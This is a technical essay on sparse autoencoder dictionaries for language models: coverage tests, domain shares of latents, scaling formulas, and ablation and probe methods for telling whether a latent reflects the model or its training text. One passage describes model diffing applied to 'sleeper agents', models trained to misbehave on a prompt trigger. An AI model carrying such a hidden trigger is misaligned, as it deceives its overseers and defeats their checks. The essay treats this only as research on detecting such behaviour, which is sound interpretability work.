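A coverage test can only find gaps that someone thought to look for. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on researchers' preconceptions, even in chess, where they could define every concept exactly. Concepts in ordinary language are harder to define. Those with one-word names and reliable labels are the most convenient to test, so a list will tend to contain countries and chemical elements more than sarcasm or an attempt to mislead. The model may also use distinctions that people have no name for.

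Even a long list of concepts involves only a small part of a dictionary. If each of the 834 concepts in Peng and colleagues' test had its own latent, those latents would make up 0.6% of a dictionary of 131,072. The other 99.4% could change completely with the corpus without affecting the score.

The yes-or-no format leaves out cases where several latents together represent a concept that none of them detects alone. For example, Templeton and colleagues suggest that a dictionary could identify New York City by combining a latent for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York State. Quantities such as dates and temperatures also fit the format poorly, because researchers have to divide them into categories before testing for them.

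The source of the list can bias a comparison between corpora. A list of concepts found by reading chat logs will probably favour a dictionary trained on chat. A fairer list would include concepts from each corpus and some from a third source, and the results for each group would be kept separate.

Some researchers hope to avoid checking dictionaries against a list of concepts by narrowing the corpus until the dictionary can represent everything in it. *Resurrecting the Salmon* reports that its medical dictionaries left little variance unexplained, and cites this as evidence that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. But rare concepts barely affect the variance explained, so a medical dictionary could still lack a latent for a rare disease.

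## How many latents go to each subject area

A coverage test leaves most of a dictionary unexamined, so researchers can also compare whole dictionaries by domain share, the fraction of live latents that belong to one subject area. Deciding which latents belong to a subject is difficult because many fire on several kinds of text.

### Three ways to assign a latent

One way to assign latents to subject areas is to compare how often they fire in each. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for two audio models and assigned a latent to speech, music or other sounds if its firing rate there exceeded its rate in the other domains by a set gap. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) instead used a ratio, calling a latent specific to a language only if its rate in every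 other language was less than half as high. A rare latent that fires on 0.5% of code tokens and never elsewhere would pass any ratio test but fail a gap test of 4 percentage points, the smallest gap that Aparin and colleagues used.

Another rule assigns each latent to the domain where its activations have the largest sum. A stricter version requires that domain to contain more than half of the latent's total activation across all domains.

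The remaining rule uses a written description. A person or a language model reads the passages that activate the latent most strongly, describes what they have in common, and names a subject. The reader usually sees only a few dozen passages, so weaker activations don't affect the choice.

The three rules can each give a different answer. A hypothetical example is a latent for reference numbers, evaluated on text with 1 million tokens from each of three domains.

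| Domain | Tokens on which it fires | Average activation when it fires | Total activation | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 30,000 | 1 | 30,000 | 33% |
| Biology papers | 10,000 | 5 | 50,000 | 54% |
| Court opinions | 1,000 | 12 | 12,000 | 13% |

The latent fires weakly on array indices in code, more strongly on numbered citations in biology papers, and most strongly on section numbers in court opinions. It belongs to code by firing rate, since it fires three times as often there as in biology, but to biology by total activation. Someone describing it from its top examples would call it a legal latent. A rule that requires a gap of 4 percentage points between firing rates would leave it unassigned, because its highest firing rate is 3%.

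Different rules for assigning latents to subject areas are reasonable for different purposes, so a subject area's share of the latents is hard to interpret unless researchers also state the rule they used. If they choose the rule after seeing the counts, they could pick the one that gives the largest difference between corpora.

### Evaluation text and awkward latents

Changing the evaluation text can change a latent's assignment even when the rule stays the same. If the text in the example had 8 million tokens of code instead of 1 million, code would account for 79% of the latent's total activation, and the latent would move from biology to code. Firing rates don't depend on domain size in this way, although small samples make them less precise. Domain size also affects descriptions, because a larger domain has more chances to supply the top examples.

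Any comparison of firing patterns requires running both dictionaries on the same evaluation text, and here that text should contain equal amounts from each domain. It should also come from outside both training corpora and cover each domain broadly, since a code sample containing only Python could miss latents for other programming languages.

Some latents don't fit into any domain. A latent for chess notation would look dead on text that contains no chess, so researchers should also check for activity on samples of both training corpora. Latents that fire only on those samples can go into an "other" group. Latents that never fire are excluded when calculating shares, but their number still matters because it affects how many latents a given share represents. A 20% share is 2,000 latents in a dictionary with 10,000 live latents and 3,000 in one with 15,000.

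Very dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, also need their own group. Some of them track general properties, such as a token's position in the passage. A rule based on gaps favours them because only a latent that fires often can have a large gap.

Andrylie and colleagues show how much counting only dense latents can affect the results. They studied 15 languages, using public dictionaries for the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. To count as specific to a language, a latent had to fire on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in that language. Only 540 of about 2.1 million latents qualified. The dictionaries' training corpus was 74% English, yet the five main languages of the corpus, including English, had fewer of these latents than the other languages did. A possible reason is that a common language gets many narrow latents, none of which fires in nearly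 every sentence, while a rare language gets a few broad ones. If so, a count of all latents could give the opposite ranking.

Latents that fire across domains are the hardest to count. Suppose 15% of a dictionary's live latents are specific to code, 45% are specific to prose and 40% fire equally on both. Code's share is 15% if researchers include the shared latents in the total, 25% if they leave them out, and 35% if they split each one equally between the two domains. The simplest solution is to report shared latents as a separate group. Splitting them makes the domains look more equal than they are, and a change in the number of shared latents could look like a change in code's share.

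### What a single cut-off predicts

A simple model predicts how domain share should change with the corpus. Let *w<sub>d</sub>* be the fraction of the corpus that comes from domain *d*. Within each domain, suppose that the *r*-th most common concept has prevalence *Cr*<sup>−*a*</sup>, with the same *C* and *a* in every domain. If no concept appears in more than one domain, its prevalence in the whole corpus is

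$$p_{d,r} = w_d\,C\,r^{-a}$$

Suppose also that the dictionary has one latent for each concept with a prevalence of at least *c*, and none for rarer concepts. Solving for *r* gives the number of latents for each domain:

$$n_d = \left(\frac{w_d\,C}{c}\right)^{1/a}$$

The constants cancel when we compare two domains:

$$\frac{n_1}{n_2} = \left(\frac{w_1}{w_2}\right)^{1/a}$$

The following table applies the formula to a corpus of code and prose.

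| Code in the corpus | Code latents, *a* = 1 | Code latents, *a* = 1.5 | Code latents, *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 25% |
| 20% | 20% | 28% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

These figures are illustrative rather than measured. When *a* is 2, a corpus with nine times as much prose as code produces only three times as many prose latents as code latents, because each further concept is much rarer than the last. The smaller domain therefore gets more than its proportional share. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, doubling code from 10% to 20% of the corpus adds about 1,370 code latents and removes as many prose latents.

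There is some evidence for a single cut-off across subjects. The four groups of concepts that Templeton and colleagues studied needed similar frequencies to get a latent, and Peng and colleagues' recovery theorem ranks concepts by prevalence, regardless of subject. The cut-off in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries was gradual, but this doesn't affect the ratio if the list of concepts is long and each concept's chance of getting a latent depends only on its prevalence.

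The exponent is much less certain. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they fire. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, firing rates fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.74 in one dictionary and 0.57 in the other. Taken at face value, these exponents imply that if 10% of a corpus were code, only 5% or 2% of the latents, respectively, would be code latents.

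Michaud and colleagues interpret the slopes differently. They write the exponent as 1 + α and suggest that α is about 0.5 to 0.7, but by that definition the measured slopes would make α negative. They also warn that latents may not correspond to concepts one to one. If so, the slopes don't give the exponent for concepts. Another estimate, which they call highly speculative, is based on how quickly language models improve with size. It puts the exponent between 1.07 and 1.34, which would give code 11–16% of the latents. It is therefore unclear whether a small domain's share of the latents should be larger or smaller than its share of the corpus.

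### Unequal strengths, shared concepts and curves

The formula assumes that all concepts are equally strong when active. In the earlier value calculation, however, a latent's value depends on its mean squared activation as well as its prevalence. If the mean squared activation is *k* times as large for code as for prose, the ratio of code latents to prose latents rises by a factor of *k*<sup>1/*a*</sup>. With 10% code, *a* = 2 and *k* = 4, code would get 40% of the latents instead of 25%.

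The training method may strengthen this effect. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens. In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that rare latents with very large activations can therefore crowd out weaker ones that fire more consistently. They changed the method so that only latents with high scores across the batch could compete. On the same text, the proportion of latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens was two to three times as high in some versions. The training method can therefore change the mix of latents even when the corpus stays the same, but this result doesn't establish that crowding is the reason. They tried to test the crowding explanation on artificial data with known features, but couldn't complete the test because their new method reconstructed those data poorly.

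Concepts shared across domains weaken the link between a domain's share of the corpus and its share of the latents. If a concept such as "number" has a prevalence of 2% in both code and prose, its prevalence is 2% in any mixture of the two, so its latent stays in the dictionary when the proportions change. If half of all latents were of this kind and the other half followed the formula with an exponent of 2, a corpus with 10% code would have 12.5% code latents instead of 25%.

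Curved structures, such as the circle of dates described earlier, could cause a larger error. Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points around a circle and found that extra latents kept lowering the loss slightly, because each latent could cover a shorter arc. If such a structure is common in the corpus, adding latents to it might lower the loss more than giving rarer concepts their first latent.

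To study this, they suppose that the loss on a structure with *n* latents falls as *n*<sup>−β</sup>. The best number of latents for a structure with prevalence *p* is then proportional to *p*<sup>1/(1+β)</sup>. Applying this to two domains gives two cases. If *a* is less than 1 + β, most extra latents go to new structures and the ratio of latents is still (*w*₁/*w*₂)<sup>1/*a*</sup>. If *a* is greater than 1 + β, common structures absorb most of the latents in a very wide dictionary, and the ratio becomes

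$$\frac{n_1}{n_2} \approx \left(\frac{w_1}{w_2}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions. With that value and an exponent of 2, about 11% of latents would go to code in a corpus with 10% code, instead of 25%.

This calculation assumes that both domains contain the same kinds of structure. In one simulation, only the most common feature was curved. A dictionary of 100 million latents then represented only 3 million features, because the curved one took about 97 million latents. That single concept would give its subject area about 97% of the dictionary.

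Real dictionaries may avoid this problem. When the synthetic points also varied in their distance from the centre, as real activations vary in strength, extra latents stopped helping at about two per dimension. Latents that crowd along a curve should have nearly parallel directions, but Michaud and colleagues found few nearly parallel latents in Gemma Scope. One dictionary had some, but the nearest neighbour of each was dead, so the pairs weren't dividing up a curve. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether curved structures absorb many latents in practice.

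### Speech, music and other sounds

Aparin and colleagues provide the most detailed published counts by domain, but for audio rather than text. They trained dictionaries of 6,144 latents for every layer of two models, the speech recogniser Whisper and the speech model HuBERT. About 40% of the training activations came from speech, 45% from music and 15% from other sounds, such as alarms and laughter.

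The study measured two firing rates for each latent. The frame-level rate is the fraction of time steps, at 50 per second, on which the latent fires. The audio-level rate is the fraction of recordings in which it fires at least once. By the audio-level rate, about 20–28% of latents in the Whisper dictionaries were specific to music. The share specific to speech peaked at about 13% in the middle layers and fell to a few per cent by layer 7. Almost no latents were specific to other sounds.

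The proportions of the corpus don't explain these counts. Music's share of the corpus was 1.125 times that of speech, but music had at least 1.5 times as many latents. The formula gives a latent ratio of 1.125 with an exponent of 1 and 1.23 with an exponent of 0.57. The share of speech latents also fell sharply between neighbouring layers. Every layer's dictionary was trained on the same data, so the drop must reflect how the model processes sound or how well the rule detects speech latents at each layer.

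Other sounds have so few latents largely because of overlap with music. Aparin and colleagues compare the domains in pairs as well as all together, so a latent that fires on both music and other sounds, but rarely on speech, can qualify for both domains. Nearly all the latents for other sounds also qualified for music, and the layer-by-layer counts include only latents that belong to a single domain. The low count therefore reflects the false assumption that domains share no concepts, and it doesn't show that the dictionaries can't represent alarms or laughter.

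The audio-level rate also has the weakness of rising with recording length, because a latent has more chances to fire in a longer recording. A latent that fired at random on 1% of time steps would be active in 39% of one-second clips and 99% of ten-second clips. It could therefore pass a gap test of 50 percentage points between two domains that differed only in recording length. By the frame-level rate, the share for speech rose from only about 2% at layer 6 of Whisper to 3.5% at layer 7, whereas the audio-level share fell.

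A captioning model also described the sounds that activated each latent, and a language model summarised the captions into labels. Most of these labels were about speech, even for Whisper, where firing rates had assigned more latents to music. Aparin and colleagues point out that their test recordings were largely speech, which may have hidden rarer responses to music or other sounds. The captions were also vague about speech, describing a latent for the sound "ba" as "a man is speaking".

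### Latents added for one domain

Another way to study a domain is to add latents for it to an existing dictionary. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) do this in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, using a method they call SAE Boost. They freeze a general dictionary, run it on text from one domain, and train a second, smaller dictionary to predict the first one's reconstruction errors. They then add the two outputs to get the final reconstruction.

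They applied the method to Qwen2.5 7B, after training its general dictionary on educational web pages. Each domain received 1,024 extra latents, trained on 1 billion tokens, and about five of these latents were active per token.

| Domain | Variance explained before | Variance explained after |
|---|---|---|
| UN debates | 69% | 77% |
| Chemistry | 57% | 72% |
| Russian | 46% | 73% |
| Japanese | 35% | 70% |

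The general dictionary was least suited to Japanese, and the extra latents helped most there. They hardly fired outside their domain. The chemistry latents added about five active latents per token on chemistry text but only about one on general web text. They were also less similar to existing latents than those added by two other extension methods, as measured by each new latent's highest cosine similarity with any existing one. This is partly because the method trains the new latents only on what the general dictionary missed.

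These results show that a general dictionary can lack useful latents for a domain. They don't show how many latents the domain would get in ordinary training, because Koriagin and colleagues chose the number. Adding 1,024 latents to a dictionary of 32,768 gives the new domain about 3% of the total, whether that domain is chemistry or Japanese.

When Koriagin and colleagues instead continued training the whole dictionary on UN debates, the variance explained on that domain rose to 85%, but on general text it fell from 72% to 52%. This is consistent with domains competing for a fixed number of latents. But explained variance doesn't measure how many latents changed subject, because training can also improve a reconstruction by slightly adjusting many existing latents. They also tried several mixtures of general and domain text in this kind of training, but again reported explained variance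 rather than latent counts.

### The missing experiment

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison between two corpora. For both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, one set of dictionaries was trained on English Wikipedia and another on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in 21 languages, with the same settings and number of training steps. The multilingual dictionaries were better for steering Gemma's output into a chosen language, but the gains for Llama were smaller and less consistent. The paper suggests this is because features of other languages are weak or missing in English-only dictionaries, but it doesn't count the latents for each language.

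Even with latent counts, these two corpora would not be enough to test the power-law formula. Whatever the exponent, the formula predicts no latents for the other languages when the corpus contains only one, and equal numbers for all languages when they are mixed equally. Estimating the exponent would require corpora that mix languages in unequal amounts.

No published study appears to have varied the mixture in small steps and counted the latents for each domain. Such a study could train dictionaries on corpora with, say, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% code, using several seeds for each. Taking logarithms of the formula gives a straight line:

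$$\log\frac{n_{\text{code}}}{n_{\text{prose}}} = \frac{1}{a}\,\log\frac{w_{\text{code}}}{w_{\text{prose}}} + b$$

Because the constant *b* allows code and prose to differ in activation strength and in *C*, the slope would estimate 1/*a* even if they do. A curved line would be evidence against the model. The domains might have different exponents, or one of them might be running out of concepts.

### More latents without more concepts

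Giving a larger share of latents to a subject area doesn't necessarily improve coverage of it. Suppose one dictionary has a single latent for function definitions, and another, trained on more code, has five, one for each of five programming languages. Testing only whether each dictionary can detect function definitions in each language might show no improvement from the four extra latents. Coverage could even be worse in the second dictionary if none of its latents detects function definitions in general.

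Counts by subject also include concepts at several levels of detail. Peng and colleagues searched a dictionary of 131,072 latents for the Gemini embedding model for pairs in which one latent's activity largely implies another's. They found 114,762 such pairs, including a chain that runs from music to jazz to John Coltrane. All three latents would count towards the share for music. In their experiments, wider dictionaries had about as many broad latents as narrow dictionaries and a larger number of specific ones, but Peng and colleagues varied the width, not the corpus.

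Researchers can assess what extra latents contribute by checking whether each one fires only where an existing latent already fires, and whether it detects a concept that no latent detected before. A latent for a rare programming language might fire only where a general code latent already fires but still detect a new concept, because it could distinguish that language from others when the general latent couldn't.

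A small share of latents can also be enough to identify a passage's language. Andrylie and colleagues did this for 15 languages by counting which group of their 540 language-specific latents fired most often. These latents made up less than 0.03% of the dictionaries, but the results were comparable to those of fastText, a standard language classifier.

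## What a dictionary says about the model and what it says about the text

Suppose an auditor trains several dictionaries for the same model, some on web pages and others on court opinions. A latent for docket numbers appears in every dictionary trained on court opinions and in none of the others. The model may have a feature for docket numbers, or the autoencoder may have learned a pattern in court opinions that the model never uses. The match rate, coverage and domain share can't show which is true, because none of them measures what the model does with its activations.

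### From "only with this corpus" to "an artefact of this corpus"

The argument that the latent is an artefact has three premises:

1. The latent appears reliably with court opinions and never with web pages.
2. The model is the same in both cases, so the text must explain the difference.
3. If the model had a feature for docket numbers, the dictionaries trained on web pages would have a latent for it.

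These premises would imply that the model has no such feature. The auditor can check premise 1 by training several dictionaries on each corpus, since many latents appear with some random seeds and not others. Premise 2 holds if the other settings match. But premise 3 is false, because a dictionary leaves out concepts that add little to the average error on its training corpus. If docket numbers make up 1% of the tokens in court opinions and one in 10 million on web pages, a latent for them reduces the average error 100,000 times as much in the first corpus. The model could have a feature for docket numbers that it uses only when it processes legal text.

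Another problem with the argument is that the reason a latent is in the dictionary is different from what the latent represents. The training corpus affects which latents the dictionary contains, but those latents can still represent something real in the model. In the same way, a bird survey on the coast will list real gulls that a survey in a forest misses.

Bayes' rule shows how little the observation proves:

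$$\frac{P(\text{used} \mid \text{only with B})}{P(\text{unused} \mid \text{only with B})} = \frac{P(\text{used})}{P(\text{unused})} \times \frac{P(\text{only with B} \mid \text{used})}{P(\text{only with B} \mid \text{unused})}$$

Here "used" means that the model uses the concept, and B is the corpus of court opinions. A concept that is common only in court opinions will probably get a latent only in a dictionary trained on B, whether or not the model uses the concept. The last fraction is then close to 1, so the auditor should be about as uncertain as before.

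Even a latent found with every corpus may not be a feature of the model. Almost every English corpus contains many commas, so a dictionary might have a latent for commas whatever the model has learned.

### Tests for three kinds of latent

The auditor therefore has to find out which corpora produce a latent and, separately, whether the model uses it. The auditor can then distinguish latents that appear with every corpus, those that appear with one corpus but represent something the model uses, and those that only describe the text.

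To find latents that appear with every corpus, the auditor repeats the matching and looks for latents that have a counterpart in, say, 90% of the dictionaries trained on each corpus. The corpora should differ in format as well as subject. Otherwise, a latent for web-page menus could pass just because every corpus came from the web.

To find out whether the model uses a latent, the auditor can ablate it, which means subtracting its contribution wherever it fires:

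$$h' = h - z_i(h)\,d_i$$

The rest of the model then runs on *h'*, and the auditor measures how much worse its predictions become. For the docket-number latent, this test has to use court opinions. The latent almost never fires on web pages, so removing it there would change almost nothing even if the model depended on it in legal text. Averaging over all tokens can also hide the effect. If the loss rises by 0.2 on the tokens where the latent fires, and these are 1% of the text, the average rise is only 0.002.

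Any change to an activation can do some damage, so the auditor needs a control, such as subtracting another vector of the same length. A random direction is a lenient control because the model may barely respond to it. The difference between two real activations, scaled to the same length, is stricter. Even a clear effect doesn't show that the latent matches a feature exactly, because subtracting a latent whose direction is at 45 degrees to a feature still removes part of that feature.

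A linear probe on the raw activations tests for the concept without a dictionary. The auditor trains it on labelled court opinions and tests it on others, then repeats this on a copy of the model with random weights. If both probes work, the tokens themselves may contain enough information to detect docket numbers, and the trained model may only be preserving that information. The auditor can also ablate the direction the probe finds to test whether the model uses the concept, even if no dictionary has a suitable latent. The probe is trained on labelled text, so it also depends on the choice of corpus.

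| Probe on the trained model | Probe on the random copy | Ablating the latent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Fails | Worse than the control | The model has learned to compute the concept and uses it |
| Works | Works | Worse than the control | The tokens reveal the concept, and the model uses it |
| Works | Works | Same as the control | The latent only describes the text |
| Works | Fails | Same as the control | The model computes the concept, but its use is unknown |
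| Fails | Fails | Worse than the control | The model uses something else, so the label is probably wrong |

The conclusion that a latent only describes the text is always provisional, because the model might have a second copy of the information that takes over after the ablation, or might use the information for a behaviour the auditor didn't measure.

### Selection from a fixed stock, or one description among many

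Researchers disagree about what the corpus does. Peng and colleagues argue that the model has a fixed stock of features and that the corpus selects among them. They draw an analogy with Swadesh lists, which are linguists' lists of concepts that have a word in essentially every language, such as "river", "red" and "to drink". Societies have described very different surroundings, yet their vocabularies overlap. The recovery theorem predicts a similar overlap between dictionaries trained on different text.

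If the model has a fixed stock of concepts, a wide enough dictionary trained on web pages should include docket numbers. Checking this would take a lot of compute, because the rule of thumb from Claude 3 Sonnet implies about 10 million live latents. Finding a concept in one ordinary dictionary but not in another can't refute the theory, because the concept may be too rare in the second corpus. A better test would look for latents that are common in both corpora but appear with nearly every seed when the dictionary is trained on one and never when it is trained on the other. Many such latents would count against a fixed stock, unless the concepts involved occur in different combinations in the two corpora.

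Paulo and Belrose instead treat a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations, as do Leask and colleagues. A dictionary trained on web pages might represent a docket number with separate latents for digits, abbreviations and legal language. That description and the other dictionary's could both be accurate, just as a street address and a pair of coordinates can identify the same house. It would then make little sense to ask which dictionary has the model's own latents, and the auditor should choose the one that works better for the task.

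About half of the latents in one set of GPT-2 dictionaries reappeared with almost every seed. This is the main difficulty for the view that many descriptions are equally good, because the latents should then vary more between seeds. But the same latents could recur because they describe the training corpus most efficiently, even if they are not the model's own features. Agreement between seeds is therefore limited evidence that the model has a fixed set of features. Agreement between dictionaries trained on very different corpora would be stronger evidence, but in the GPT-2 experiments it is much lower than agreement between seeds.

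### Dictionaries for models that have learned nothing

Much of a dictionary may describe patterns in the text that almost any network would preserve. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK dictionaries on five versions of each model, using 100 million tokens of RedPajama.

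| Version of the model | What remains in the activations |
|---|---|
| Trained model | Patterns in the text and everything the model has learned |
| All weights replaced with random numbers of similar size | A consistent starting vector for each token |
| The same, but with the trained token vectors kept | Learned similarities between tokens |
| The model before any training | A consistent starting vector for each token |
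| Trained model with new random noise in place of every token's vector | No consistent link between tokens and activations |

For each dictionary, a language model described 100 randomly chosen latents. It then used the descriptions to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a passage were the ones that activated the latent. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the version with random noise scored close to chance. The randomised versions were also closer to the trained model than to the noise on measures of reconstruction. The results were similar when the researchers trained dictionaries on 1 billion tokens, which they did for two models.

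A simple calculation shows how a random network can have interpretable latents. If an activation is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by any matrix *W* gives

$$W \sum_i z_i\,a_i = \sum_i z_i\,(W a_i)$$

A random linear layer changes the directions, but the same few coefficients stay active. Text is already sparse, since each position contains one of tens of thousands of tokens, so a random layer can preserve this sparsity. Real layers are not purely linear, but in toy experiments a random two-layer network made its inputs easier to reconstruct with few latents, sometimes even when the inputs were random noise. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving sparsity or adding to it matters more.

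The random models' latents were simpler, though. In one model with random weights throughout, a latent fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". To measure this simplicity, the researchers calculated the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log q_t$$

Here *q<sub>t</sub>* is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token *t*, taken over its strongest examples. The entropy is zero if the latent fires on only one token, and it rises as its activity spreads over more tokens. Entropy increased from layer to layer in the trained models but not in the randomised models, where it was generally lower. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well.

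Other experiments find a gap between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues found that description scores distinguished trained from random versions of a one-layer model, and the randomised versions of the smallest Pythia model also scored relatively low. Karvonen and colleagues found much more chess structure in trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that useful chess concepts may not be rare in the way that most words are, so random networks may have less to preserve. Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer stable latents in a GPT-2 with random weights. The result from Heap and colleagues is a good reason to distrust average description scores, but it doesn't show, and they don't claim, that dictionaries for trained models contain nothing the models have learned.

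The result also affects comparisons between corpora. If a random model processes computer code, the common tokens will be brackets and keywords, and the dictionary will probably have latents for them. A change of corpus could therefore alter match rates and domain shares even in a network that has learned nothing. Such a network's dictionary might also cover concepts with one-word names, such as helium. Heap and colleagues used a single corpus, so they didn't measure the effect of changing it. Researchers could measure it by repeating a corpus comparison on a copy of the model with random weights. If the corpus effect were 40 points for the trained model and 35 for the copy, most of it could have arisen without any learning by the model.

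### Random dictionaries for a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the dictionary. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. In one version the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, and in another the encoder directions did. A milder version let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its starting direction at 0.8 or more.

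These dictionaries did surprisingly well on standard tests. With 225 active latents, the best single latent for a concept detected it with 0.70 accuracy in both the ordinary dictionary and the one with random decoder directions. With random encoder directions, the accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Descriptions of latents scored 0.90 for the ordinary dictionary and 0.88 for the mild version.

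The researchers also tested causal edits, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about the language spoken there. The ordinary dictionary scored about 0.72–0.74, the dictionary with random decoder directions scored 0.57–0.62, and the mild version scored up to 0.78. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the individual latents are features of the model.

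The mild version is less random than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. A random direction in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with a given feature. The editing test also trains a mask over any number of latents, so it could combine many random directions into one useful edit, which isn't possible when ablating a single latent. An auditor can still use a random dictionary as a control by choosing a latent from it in the same way and comparing the effects of ablating the two latents.

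Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, four types of dictionary explained 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%, mainly the most common ones. The data had a fixed set of features by construction, and frequency largely determined which ones the dictionaries found, but good reconstruction did not show that they had found most of them.

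### Crossing models with corpora

Researchers can separate the model's influence from the text's by training dictionaries for several models on several corpora. The invented figures below show how many of ten dictionaries contain each of three latents.

| Latent | Random model, chat text | Base model, chat text | Chat model, chat text | Base model, web text | Chat model, web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
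| The speaker label "Assistant" | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| A polite request | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| The model is about to refuse | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

All three latents appear only with chat text, so a comparison of corpora alone would treat them alike. The table suggests that almost any network preserves the speaker label, that the base model learned about polite requests in pretraining, and that chat training produced the refusal latent. A statistical interaction captures the last case:

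$$\left(n_{\text{chat model, chat text}} - n_{\text{chat model, web text}}\right) - \left(n_{\text{base model, chat text}} - n_{\text{base model, web text}}\right)$$

This is 9 for refusal and 0 for the other two. Finding a latent in the random model doesn't show that the trained model ignores it, since trained models also use token identity. The auditor would still have to ablate the latent. The random model's latents also have to be matched by firing pattern, because its directions are unrelated to those of the trained models.

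Kissane and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for each combination of model (base or chat) and text (web or chat). Galichin and colleagues instead applied a single base-model dictionary to new text and then to the chat model. They did not include the chat model on pretraining text, so their estimates of the effects of changing the text and changing the model could depend on which was changed first.

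In a separate test, the researchers ran both models on the same pretraining text and compared their activations token by token. In the layers they studied, the cosine similarity was below 0.9 for about 13–17% of tokens. On those tokens, the latents active for both models made up 10–50% of those active for either. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning changes when existing features are active. This shows that changing the model can change which latents fire even when the text stays the same, but the overlap figures cover only tokens chosen because the models' activations differed.

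Anthropic researchers had already separated the two changes in December 2024 with a method called stage-wise model diffing. They started with a dictionary trained on a base model and ordinary text, then continued training it in two steps, changing the text in one and the model in the other. They did this in both orders. Each latent keeps its index throughout, so researchers can measure how far its direction rotates at each step without matching latents between dictionaries. The team tested the method on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt.

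If a latent rotates when the model changes on both routes, the change of text probably doesn't explain the rotation. But latents can also drift simply because training continues. Researchers could measure this drift with a control dictionary trained for the same number of steps with neither change. The shared starting point is also a limitation, because a dictionary can represent something new only by repurposing latents it already has. The method is therefore better for identifying what changed than for producing an independent inventory of either model.

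### Text that the model writes itself

*FaithfulSAE* proposes training dictionaries only on text the model itself generates. The researchers give the model just the marker that begins a sequence and let it generate about 100 million tokens. They argue that training a dictionary on text unlike what the model learned from can produce "fake features" and make dictionaries less stable.

They measured stability by seed agreement, with one-to-one matching at a cosine of 0.7. For Pythia 2.8B, agreement was 29.1% on the model's own text. On three collections of instructions, it was 22.3% (Alpaca), 22.1% (Open-Instruct) and 12.8% (FLAN). For Pythia 1.4B, the figures in the same order were 71.5%, 71.4%, 71.3% and 61.1%. In this smaller model, the difference between its own text and Alpaca is about ten latents out of 14,336, so only FLAN is clearly lower.

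Agreement was also lower on text written by a sibling model. Pythia 2.8B scored 22.9% on text from Pythia 1.4B, and Pythia 1.4B scored 68.9% on text from Pythia 2.8B. These scores are consistent with the idea that a model's own text suits it best, but the comparison with web text is not.

| Model | Own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
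| Gemma 2 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

The model's own text had the lowest seed agreement in four of the five models. For GPT-2, it fell between the two web collections. The ranking is uncertain because some of the gaps are tiny and each figure comes from one pair of dictionaries. The researchers suggest that web text is well within what these models learned and that the models' generated text isn't varied enough. Gemma, for example, began its passages with only 0.4% of the tokens in its vocabulary. Seed agreement measures how reproducible the latents are, not whether the model uses them.

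The researchers also defined a fake feature as a latent that fires on random token sequences more than 10% of the time. Dictionaries trained on a model's own text had a smaller share of fake features for five of seven models. The exceptions were the two Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile.

This measure mostly detects latents that fire very often. If 48 of 12,288 latents can fire on each token, as in the GPT-2 dictionaries, fewer than 480 can fire on more than 10% of tokens, so at least 96% of the dictionary would pass on any text. Even if the model made no use of a latent for docket numbers, that latent would pass because it never fires on random tokens. A latent that detects incoherent text would fail, even if the model used it to predict what comes next. A low share of fake features therefore isn't evidence that the corpus had little influence.

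The dictionaries trained on the models' own text did better in another test. The researchers trained classifiers on reconstructed activations for three tasks and six models, and these dictionaries gave the best result in 12 of the 18 cases. This suggests that their reconstructions kept useful information, but it doesn't show which latents were features of the models.

A dictionary trained on the model's own text still depends on what that text contains. The model tends to write about things roughly as often as they appeared in pretraining, so a rare concept will usually remain rare and may still lack a latent. The sampling method also affects the corpus, since a higher temperature would produce more unusual text. Models also process text that they would seldom write, such as misspelled questions or attempts to bypass their safeguards. An auditor who wants to know how a model handles such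 prompts needs a corpus that includes them.

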